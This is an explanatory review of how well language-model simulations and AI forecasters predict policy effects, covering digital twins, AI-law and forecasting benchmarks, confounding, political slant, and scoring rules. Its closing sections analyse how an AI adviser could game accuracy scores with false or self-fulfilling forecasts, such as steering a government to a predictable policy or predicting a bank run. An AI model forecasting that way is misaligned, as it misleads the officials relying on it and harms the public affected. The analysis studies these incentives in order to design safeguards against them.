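Some researchers score simulated people against how a real population behaved under a policy. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, used ten personas to predict how often people in the United Arab Emirates went to work, shops, parks and other places under COVID-19 restrictions. The personas' average error across six categories was 21 percent lower than that of a statistical model. However, they were more accurate in only three categories and less accurate in the other three. Their overall lead came entirely from workplaces, where the statistical model was off by 70 percentage points. Without workplaces, the personas' average error was 18 percent higher than the model's.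 The personas' raw answers were also far off until the researchers rescaled them using a year of real movement data, which a government considering a new kind of policy would not have.

### Twins of real people

A simulated population is easier to trust if each simulated person behaves like a real one. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested whether simulated people do so, using a panel of more than 2,000 Americans. Each person had answered 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. To create each "digital twin", the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's answers and asked it to respond as that person. Chetty and colleagues use the same term for their earnings predictions, which work quite differently.

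The team then ran 19 studies on samples of the panel and on their twins, covering subjects such as politics, privacy and job applications. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged 0.197, which means the twins account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

The twins look much better when scored by how close their answers are to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 4, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 83 percent. The twins averaged 75 percent. In an earlier study of the same panel, people who answered the same questions twice scored 82 percent against their own earlier answers. But answers picked at random scored 63 percent, and simple personas built from 14 facts such as age, income and party did about as well as the full twins. The 500 answers improved the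 correlation, which means they helped the model tell people apart, without improving its estimates of the population's average answer.

Those averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly as accurate as the average of ten real people's answers. The twins' answers also varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were less accurate on politics than on social questions or personality, and more accurate for people who were well educated, well off and politically moderate. These weaknesses matter to a ministry because many reforms are politically divisive and many are meant for people on low incomes.

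One clear advantage of the twins was that they needed no results from the actual study, whereas a conventional machine-learning method would have needed results from about 180 participants to match their correlation.

### Right on average, wrong about people

A simulation's averages can be right even when its predictions for individuals are wrong, because the individual errors cancel out, as with the German pension model AVID. In Mi and colleagues' model, the distribution of predicted household spending overlapped with the real distribution by 94.9 percent, although the model was poor at predicting how a given household's spending would change. Those individual errors may not matter if a ministry only needs the total revenue from a sales tax.

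Errors in the distribution of effects matter when the policy depends on who is affected or how badly. Suppose a reform costs households £100 a month on average, and the government will compensate any household that loses more than £200 a month. Actual losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £60. The simulation has the right average but, like the digital twins, too little spread, with a standard deviation of £30. Out of a million households, about 48,000 would qualify for compensation, but the simulation predicts about 400.

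Mi and colleagues' model has a similar gap at the bottom of the distribution. In the real data, 24 percent of people worked no hours, but in the model only 7 percent did. If a government used the model to forecast the effect of a benefit for people without work, the simulation would include less than a third of those people.

Errors that differ between groups do a different kind of damage, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain. Write *Z* for a characteristic such as being on a low income and ε for the simulation's error about each person. The estimated effect of *Z* is then off by

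bias = Cov(*Z*, ε) / Var(*Z*).

When *Z* divides people into two groups, this equals the difference between the groups' average errors. If a simulation overstates poor households' response to a tax by 2 percentage points and understates rich households' response by 2, its average error is zero for groups of equal size. But the gap between rich and poor, which a distributional analysis measures, is off by 4 points. High accuracy does not prevent such errors. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a language model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but estimates based on those labels were still off by about 30 percent, and their 95 percent ranges contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

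### Who gains and who loses from AI laws

Many simulations have never been tested against real data. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models as simulated agents and found that 15 relied on plausibility alone for validation. Plausibility is weak evidence because language models are trained to produce plausible text, so their output tends to look plausible even when it is wrong. In one of Karten and colleagues' runs, which used Llama, two of three workers kept voting each other in as planner and left the third about 25 percent worse off. This resembles a familiar worry about majority rule, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because Llama's training data probably included many discussions of that worry.

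Le and colleagues built a test from the public record instead. They collected 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents on AI. For 679 policy cases, human annotators recorded which actors the policy affected, what those actors did and whether the policy helped or harmed them, citing evidence for each entry. The actors fall into 34 types, such as startups, insurers and state legislatures. In the main test, language models predicted whether policies from 2024 onwards would help or harm each affected actor.

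The models made this forecast in several ways and were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for identifying the actors that were harmed and one for identifying those that were helped. Each score is higher when the forecaster finds more of the right actors and wrongly includes fewer others.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One joint forecast for all the actors | 0.77 |
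| A separate agent for each actor | 0.65 |
| Separate agents that see each other's answers and revise once | 0.64 |
| Separate agents that exchange messages for three rounds | 0.70 |
| Always giving the more common answer | 0.39 |

Splitting the forecast between agents made it worse. Le and colleagues attribute this to lost context, since a rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers and regulators for the same reason that it harms the platforms. The separate agents also answered far too often that a policy affected them, when on average a policy affected about five of the 34 types of actor.

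Letting agents talk to each other does not reliably raise the score. Messages raised it from 0.65 to 0.70 in the main comparison, but in another test, on 20 policies, it fell from 0.74 to 0.65 as agents tried to persuade each other. Longer descriptions of each actor's interests also had mixed effects, raising GPT-3.5's score from 0.64 to 0.70 but cutting DeepSeek-V3's from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding examples of how similar actors had fared under earlier policies brought both models above 0.7. These results suggest that a ministry building simulated firms should focus on collecting records of past policies rather than writing personas.

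The main test model, a version of GPT-3.5, is very old. Le and colleagues chose it because its training data ended in September 2021, well before the policies in the test. But it correctly answered four of six questions about events from 2023 or later, so either the questions were easy to guess or the model had been trained on some later text. Two newer models also did better with a joint forecast than with separate agents, but their training data ran into 2024 and overlapped with the test period. Current models may be much better at playing separate actors, but this benchmark can't show whether they are.

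The benchmark also included predicting whether each policy would be adopted, and a trivial rule was hard to beat on this task. Guessing from the jurisdiction alone gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on adopted and on failed policies) of 0.86. A language model given information about the policy scored 0.80, and one also given the events leading up to it scored 0.89. Without the trivial rule for comparison, the score of 0.80 would have looked like evidence that the model could predict political outcomes well.

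Le and colleagues did not score the simulated deals between actors, although these are the most vivid part of the output. In one run, agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working with the other on a government programme that gives researchers computing power. In reality, the two companies made separate commitments to the programme, as did four other firms. In a simulation of American controls on chip exports, agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When the researchers told the agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. An official who read only one of the two transcripts could draw the wrong conclusion about whether a deal was possible.

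### Five rule changes at Weibo

The benchmark for AI laws covers only the direction of each effect. The Weibo test in *No Note Is an Island* also covers how activity develops day by day. Between November 2023 and October 2025, the platform changed its rules for fact-checking notes five times. One change introduced payments of 5 to 50 yuan for approved notes. Forecasters saw each new rule and the activity before it. Across the five changes, they answered 40 questions about whether four measures, such as the number of notes submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same over two periods.

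| Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 52% |
| 12 people, on average | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39% |

Random guessing would give 33 percent. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the human forecasters is large, but all 40 questions concern the same five rule changes, so a surprise after one of them could affect eight answers. Every test period also ended before April 2026, which Vivalt gives as GPT-6 Astra's training cut-off. The researchers calculated the answers from their own archive, which makes direct memorisation less likely, but the training data could have included reports of how the changes turned out.

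For the daily forecasts, the researchers used an agent-based model, a program in which simulated users follow set rules. Language models set the program's parameters after reading the new policy and the first 10 or 30 days of activity under it, and the program then forecast the next 20 or 60 days. The forecasts barely tracked actual daily activity, with average correlations from −0.10 to 0.16 depending on the language model and the measure. GPT-6 Astra did no better than the other models. Some of this error is excusable because daily activity also varies for reasons unrelated to the policy. But the forecasts were smooth curves that missed peaks and reversals as well, so a manager could not have relied on them to decide how many reviewers to hire for the busiest week.

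### Two ways to use simulated people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two sound uses of simulated people. The first is exploration, in which a researcher tries many versions of a study on simulated participants and runs only the most promising with real people. A ministry could do the same with twenty versions of a benefit letter. The simulation can be fairly inaccurate and still save money, because the real trial will show if a chosen letter works badly. However, the simulation may also discard the best letter, and the ministry won't find out because the trial doesn't include discarded letters.

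Researchers make a mistake when they skip a real trial because a simulation has matched earlier experiments. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects but also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where the human participants had shown none. A ministry would miss this fault if it tested the simulation only on policies known to work. Simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if the model did not see the test material in training and its errors do not distort the researcher's estimate. To establish the second condition, researchers would have to know so much about the human answers that they would hardly need the simulation.

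The second sound use, statistical calibration, combines a large simulated sample with a smaller human one and corrects the difference between them. A simple version is

corrected average = *H* + λ(*S*ₐₗₗ − *S*ₕ).

Here *H* is the average answer of the real people, *S*ₕ is the average answer of their simulated counterparts, and *S*ₐₗₗ is the average over the whole simulated population. The weight λ sets how much the simulation counts. Suppose a ministry simulates 100,000 drivers, who cut their driving by 6 percent on average after a rise in fuel tax. It also has data on 500 real drivers, who cut theirs by 3.5 percent, while their simulated counterparts cut theirs by 5.5 percent. With λ set to 1, the corrected estimate is 3.5 + (6 − 5.5), or 4 percent. The correction removes the simulation's 2-point exaggeration but keeps its evidence that the 500 drivers are slightly less responsive than drivers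 in general.

The precision the simulation adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its answers and real people's answers. If the simulated sample is very large and the analyst chooses the best λ, *n* real people give as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − ρ²) real people would without the simulation.

| Correlation with real answers | 1,000 real people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 |
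| 0.8 | 2,778 |

At the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found, adding the twins to a survey of 1,000 people would be equivalent to surveying 42 more. With λ fixed at 1, twins with such a weak correlation could make the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. Hullman and colleagues also expect modest gains where behaviour varies a lot.

The correction works only if the human sample represents the population. Correcting the overall average does not correct the average for each group, so a ministry that wants separate results for poor pensioners needs enough poor pensioners in its human sample. The correction also moves the simulation towards whatever the human data measure. If those data are survey answers about how drivers would respond to a fuel tax, the corrected figure estimates what drivers say they would do, which may differ from what they do when the tax arrives.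 For a reform that no government has tried, the ministry would have to run a pilot to collect real responses. The simulation could then make the pilot's results more precise but could not replace the pilot.

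## Forecasting contests on real events

In forecasting contests, organisers publish questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter. AI systems and people answer with probabilities, which are scored once the outcomes are known. Contests largely avoid leakage because the answers do not exist yet when forecasters respond. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites leakage as a reason to distrust several papers in which language models beat top human forecasters on questions that had already been settled.

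### Scoring a probability

A common measure is the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a set of probabilities:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Here *n* is the number of questions, *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an interest rate cut an 80 percent chance, a rail strike 30 percent and the passage of a bill 60 percent. The rate cut happens and the other two do not. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the score is their average, 0.163. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25.

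Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence should expect a worse score. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 percent chance, their expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent, where lower is better.

ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), converts the Brier score into an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 100, always answering "50 percent" scores 50, and the forecaster above scores 60.

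### How quickly AI caught up

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares AI systems with people on a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, of which people answered a random 200. The strongest human competitors are "superforecasters", whom researchers identified by their records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

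AI systems probably matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 percent of the time. By October, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the ForecastBench index and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61, so an official who asks a standard chatbot for a forecast should not expect the top system's accuracy.

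The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so they and today's AI systems have answered different questions. FRI adjusts for question difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring AI against this 2024 baseline. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. FRI planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

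Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by asking a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading AI bots the same questions in the same season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
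| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the bots and the professional forecasters nearly closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus gave the bots 348 questions and the professionals 96 of them. In spring 2026, it scored the bots on 297 questions and compared the two teams on 99. The 95 percent range for the spring result ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better or modestly worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports another statistical tie in summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in spring.

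The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held the top spot and five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. AI systems finished first and second, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and no AI had won the contest before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, considers such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

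### What the questions ask

These results are good evidence that AI can forecast events over weeks or months, but very few of the questions concern the effect of a policy. The organisers do not sort questions this way, but the share can be estimated from a recent sample. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Of these, 1,344 were computer-generated from datasets, using templates about the future value of a statistic such as a share price. The other 243 came mostly from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar forecasting sites.

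Template questions about a single statistic make up 85 percent of the sample. They can't test forecasts of how a policy would change that statistic, because that would require a second forecast for a world without the policy. Most of the remaining questions must be about something observable, or nobody could settle the bets, so the share about policy effects is probably close to zero. Metaculus's 17 categories include politics, law and economics, but its typical examples are Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI will file to sell shares. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one AI forecasting system, criticizes contest questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings.

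Some questions are about what governments will decide. Harford reports that AI systems forecast interest rate decisions about as well as the market does. Like skill at forecasting inflation, this helps in forecasting a baseline but not necessarily the effect of a policy.

Two other features of ForecastBench limit what it can show about policy. Its resolved questions are weighted towards the shortest time horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out, while a tax reform can take years to have its full effect. Forecasters also see the current market price when they answer a market question, whereas a minister's draft bill usually has no market price to copy. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying the market price, and that none clearly beat it.

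Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds either. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that models' forecasting ability depends heavily on what they are asked and how. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them in about late 2025. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later believed that AI was still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, and FRI was preparing a better test.

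### A law that passes in bad times

Even a perfect answer to a conditional question, such as "What will unemployment be if this law passes?", can mislead readers about the law's effect. The circumstances in which the law passes may differ from those in which it doesn't in ways besides the law itself, and those differences may also affect unemployment.

Suppose a parliament is considering a job subsidy that would cut unemployment by one percentage point. There is a 50 percent chance of a recession. The parliament is much more likely to pass the subsidy if a recession comes, so out of 100 possible futures:

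| | Futures in which the law passes | Unemployment with the law | Futures in which it fails | Unemployment without the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 40 | 8% | 10 | 9% |
| No recession | 10 | 4% | 40 | 5% |
| Average | | 7.2% | | 5.8% |

A perfect forecaster would predict 7.2 percent unemployment if the law passes and 5.8 percent if it fails. A minister who subtracted one from the other would conclude that the subsidy raises unemployment by 1.4 points, but the subsidy lowers unemployment by one point in every row. The recession causes both the law and the unemployment, a problem called confounding. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares this to vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have a lower death rate, but they also tend to be richer and thinner, so the difference does not show what effect a supplement would have.

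A contest forecast estimates P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of outcome *Y* in the worlds where *X* happens. The minister needs P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* if the government makes *X* happen whatever the circumstances. The outcome does not show whether a forecast of the first is also right about the second. If the law passes and unemployment reaches the forecast 7.2 percent, the forecast earns a perfect score either way.

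One remedy is to ask for more forecasts. If the minister asks separately about a recession and about normal times, the forecaster answers "8 or 9 percent" and "4 or 5 percent", which reveals the true effect. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no circumstances would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method also requires someone to think of the right circumstances. If the parliament acts on private warnings from employers that the forecaster doesn't know about, the forecasts are still confounded.

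Researchers can test causal forecasts in a game, which they can replay from the same point. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They copy a saved game, make one change, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic, and let the computer play on. On average, each of the nine models in the main comparison forecast more accurately when told about the change. However, their Brier scores on ordinary questions about the game ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so some did worse than a forecaster who always answers "50 percent". The computer opponents also follow fixed rules and don't adapt as taxpayers and firms do.

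### Harris, Trump and political slant

Ghenis (2024), in *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, asked language models that are now long out of date how the economy would do under Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The prompt asked for a scene set in January 2026, in which a Federal Reserve economist reviews the figures for 2025, given that one of the two candidates won the 2024 election. Claude and Gemini refused to answer. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok each wrote 500 scenes per statistic, and all three forecast better results under Harris.

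| Forecast advantage under Harris | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (2017 dollars) | +$388 | +$802 |
| Poverty rate (percentage points) | −1.76 | −3.42 |
| Fine-particle air pollution (µg/m³) | −1.26 | −1.51 |

Nobody can score these gaps between the Trump and Harris forecasts, because Trump won and the results of a Harris presidency can't be observed. The models agreed on the direction of the gaps, though Grok's GDP gap was twice GPT-4o's. Their agreement is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text. The gaps don't prove political slant either, since one candidate's policies might have produced better figures.

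Later work avoids this problem by using questions with published answers. For *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals and selected 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. One example is the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. Twenty models predicted the direction of each effect. In 878 cases the published result matched one side's expectation. The models were right 70.3 percent of the time when the result matched the interventionist side and 59.8 percent when it matched the free-market side. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a gap in this direction, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a slight gap in the opposite direction. The average gap was 20 points in health care and one point in trade.

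This is better evidence of slant than the Harris and Trump forecasts, but slant is not the only possible explanation. Interventionists were right in 57.7 percent of the 878 cases, and 59.5 percent of the model predictions that matched either side matched the interventionist one. A model that defaulted to the more common result in the literature when unsure would also be more accurate on interventionist results. Whatever the cause, many models are less likely to forecast a health reform's effect correctly if it is the one free-market economists expect. Because the findings were already published, the test does not show how much the slant affects forecasts of new policies.

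Slant can also come from the news that a model reads. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) tested forecasts of betting prices on whether Russia would capture certain places in Ukraine. Models given only the price chart did better than models also given English-language context. The misleading forecasts were those in which the chance of capture rose. Without them, all three models beat a forecast of no change. The context did not worsen forecasts about diplomacy in this way, so an evaluator would have to check each subject separately for this kind of slant.

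### Errors that show before the outcome

An evaluator can find some errors without waiting for an outcome, by asking related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. Yuan and colleagues use three such checks:

- The probabilities that an event will happen and that it will not must add up to 100 percent.
- If exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities must add up to 100 percent.
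- A candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5 percent of the vote than by at least 1 percent.

On the first check, GPT-5.1, a 2025 model given access to news searches, had an average squared error of 0.047, or a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. The model might, for example, give a bill a 60 percent chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 62 percent chance of failing. At least one of those forecasts must be wrong, and a minister would not know which to use.

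Yuan and colleagues then trained a second, smaller model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them. This cut the inconsistencies by 82 to 90 percent and the Brier score by 9 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by less than 3 percent. Consistency alone does not guarantee accuracy, since a language model that reconciled the forecasts without this training removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4 percent worse.

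A ministry could apply a similar check to conditional forecasts. The forecasts with and without a law, weighted by the chance that it passes, must average out to the overall forecast. In the job subsidy example, the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, so forecasts of 7.2 and 5.8 percent imply overall unemployment of 6.5 percent. If an AI system separately forecast 6 percent, at least one of its forecasts would be mistaken. But a system that answered 7.2, 5.8 and 6.5 would pass the check, and the minister could still conclude that the subsidy destroys jobs.

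## Learning from outcomes when the forecast decides the policy

Unlike most forecasts in a contest, an AI policy adviser's forecasts affect the events they predict, because the government uses them to choose policies. If the government always adopts the policy forecast to have the best results, nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the rejected policies were right.

Suppose a government has a target for youth unemployment and must choose between a wage subsidy, which has a 60 percent chance of meeting the target, and a training scheme, which has a 10 percent chance. The adviser has estimated both chances correctly and receives a Brier score (lower is better) for its forecast of whichever policy the government adopts.

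| | Forecast for subsidy | Forecast for training | Policy adopted | Expected Brier score | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | 60% | 10% | Subsidy | 0.24 | 60% |
| False forecast for subsidy | 5% | 10% | Training | 0.09 | 10% |

The false forecast improves the adviser's score because the training scheme's result is easier to predict, and it carries no penalty because nobody tries the subsidy. The adviser would even look well calibrated, since about a tenth of the schemes it gave a 10 percent chance would succeed.

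An unintentional error can last just as long if it leads the government to reject a policy. If the adviser underestimates the subsidy's benefits, the government never adopts it and so never sees results that would show the forecast was wrong. Overestimates are easier to detect because they lead the government to adopt policies whose results it can then observe. Retraining the adviser on past results does not fix this, because the data include no results for policies the government rejected on its advice.

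When a government relies on a single adviser and always picks the option with the best forecast, any accuracy score that ignores which outcomes the government wants will sometimes reward a false forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved this in 2010.

Paying advisers for improving on an existing forecast creates a similar incentive. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and developer B 80 percent. An expert believes A's chance is actually 70 percent and agrees with the forecast for B. If the expert says so, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert claims that B's chance is below 70 percent, the manager hires A and the expert earns a reward for correcting A's forecast.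 A consultancy paid to improve on a ministry's forecasts would likewise profit most if the ministry chose the policy on which their forecasts differ most.

### Giving every policy a chance

Chen and Kash's team also found a solution, which requires the government to choose partly by lot. Every policy must have some chance of adoption, and the evaluator divides the score by that chance:

score = *s*(*P*ₐ, *o*) / *d*ₐ.

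Here *d*ₐ is the chance of adopting policy *a*, *P*ₐ is the forecast for it, *o* is the outcome and *s* is an ordinary accuracy score. The government tries a policy with a 5 percent chance one time in 20, and the score is then multiplied by 20. The rarity and the extra weight cancel on average, so each forecast matters as much as if the government had tried every policy. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones they are least likely to mark. The scheme fails if an option has no chance of being adopted, because an expert loses nothing by misjudging it.

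In the subsidy example, suppose the government adopts the policy with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time.

| | Expected score from subsidy forecast | Expected score from training forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| False forecast for subsidy | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

The false forecast now makes the adviser's score much worse, but the government must sometimes act against good advice. Over 100 such decisions with an accurate adviser, the government would adopt the training scheme about five times, despite expecting it to fail nine times in ten. It would meet its target 57.5 times on average instead of 60. This loss is small compared with the loss from following the false forecasts every time, which would meet the target only 10 times.

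The scores also become very noisy. If the government tries the training scheme and it succeeds, the squared error of 0.81 counts as 16.2, even though the adviser's 10 percent forecast was correct. An evaluator would need about 470 decisions from each adviser before the expected gap between the accurate and misleading advisers' average scores was twice its standard error, and no government makes that many comparable decisions. An evaluator who only wants to catch false forecasts can do better by looking at how often rejected policies succeed when the government tries them. With the misleading adviser, the government would try about five rejected subsidies in 100 decisions, and about three would succeed. If each really had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability of three or more successes out of five would be about 1 in 860.

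Reducing the chance of trying a rejected policy increases the noise and raises the largest possible payment to the adviser. If a government could owe an adviser up to £100,000 under ordinary scoring and has a budget of £2 million, it must give every policy at least a 5 percent chance of being tried. Chen and colleagues also concede that for a manager to risk hiring the slower developer just to keep the experts honest is "simply not credible behavior".

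The government can avoid the lottery by asking one expert for a recommendation and paying the expert according to the results, for example with a share of the money the policy saves. Chen and colleagues show that this can align the expert's interests with the government's. But the government must first turn its goals into a formula, and an adviser paid for cutting the benefits bill has no reason to care about the hardship the cuts cause unless the formula includes it.

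### When separate forecasts remove the feedback

When officials choose a policy based on a forecast, every possible forecast may turn out wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when a separate forecast for each policy solves this problem. In their example, officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large COVID-19 outbreak is above 50 percent. A large outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, so any single forecast proves wrong. But a pair of forecasts, "a large outbreak without distancing, no large outbreak with it", is correct whatever the officials decide.

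The pair works because the outcome is forecast-invariant:

P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*).

Here *Y* is the outcome, *A* is the government's action and do(*F*) means issuing forecast *F*. Once the action is fixed, changing the forecast does not change the chance of the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. In the earlier job subsidy example, the recession influenced both.

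The condition fails if people react to the forecast itself. Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast of 100,000 admissions without distancing. It issues no order, but frightened people stay at home and only 60,000 fall seriously ill. This is a realistic worry, since many American shoppers stayed away from stores in 2020 without an order. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in bank lending. A forecast that a customer will default can raise the customer's interest rate and so make default more likely. The bank can account for this by making a forecast for each interest rate, but customers may also change their payment habits to get a better rating.

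A government could keep the forecasts secret until the outcome is known, but then the legislature and the public could not examine the reasons for a policy in time to oppose it.

Forecast-invariance also does not remove the incentive to favour predictable policies. The subsidy example satisfies the condition, and the false forecast still earned a better score. Boeken and colleagues' remedy starts from the two parts of the expected squared error:

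expected squared error = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

where *f* is the forecast and *p* is the true chance. The first part is the forecaster's mistake and the second is how unpredictable the outcome is. In the first table, the forecast for the adopted policy was correct in both rows, so the whole difference between 0.24 and 0.09 came from the second part. An evaluator can remove that part if the policy produces at least two outcomes. With *n* outcomes, of which a share *p̂* are successes,

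estimated mistake = (*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose ten regions adopt the subsidy, the forecast is a 60 percent chance of success, and seven regions succeed. The squared difference between the forecast and the observed success rate is 0.010, and subtracting the estimated sampling variance of 0.023 gives −0.013. Chance can make the estimate negative, but for an accurate forecast it averages zero. This method removes the reward for a false forecast about a rejected policy but does not penalize one. It also does not work for a national policy with a single outcome.

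Boeken and colleagues also propose combining payment by results with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose any two policies differ by more than 10 percentage points in their chance of meeting the target, and the adviser earns 1 if the government meets it, plus up to 0.1 for accuracy. An adviser who steered the government to a worse but more predictable policy would lose more than 0.1 in expected payment for results and gain at most 0.1 for accuracy. However, to set the bonus, the government needs to know the smallest gap between its policies, which is partly what it hired the adviser to find out.

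### When the best score comes from a bank run

Rewarding accuracy can cause harm even when the government makes no decision. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The values in the table come from the paper's formula for how readers react.

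| Forecast chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Three forecasts come exactly true, and the Brier score does not distinguish between the one in which the bank is safe and the one in which it will probably fail. Forecasting a run with certainty gets the best score because, as in the earlier coin example, the forecast itself makes the outcome easier to predict.

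*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen without the developer intending it. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A ministry might try many advisers and keep those with the best records, which would favour those whose forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling. A system trained only on historical data, where its forecasts could not affect outcomes, might also behave differently once they can. These arguments are theoretical and do not show that any current policy adviser does this.

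Oesterheld and colleagues simulated how large the errors might be when a forecaster maximises its score. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. A forecast that is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another has an error of about that size. The figure is only a rough guide because the simulated world reacted to forecasts in a simple, linear way.

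Scoring rules can keep the error as small as the designer wants if there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect them. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no rule that scores accuracy can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, so the approach can't be used for a forecast that divides tax revenue into several ranges.

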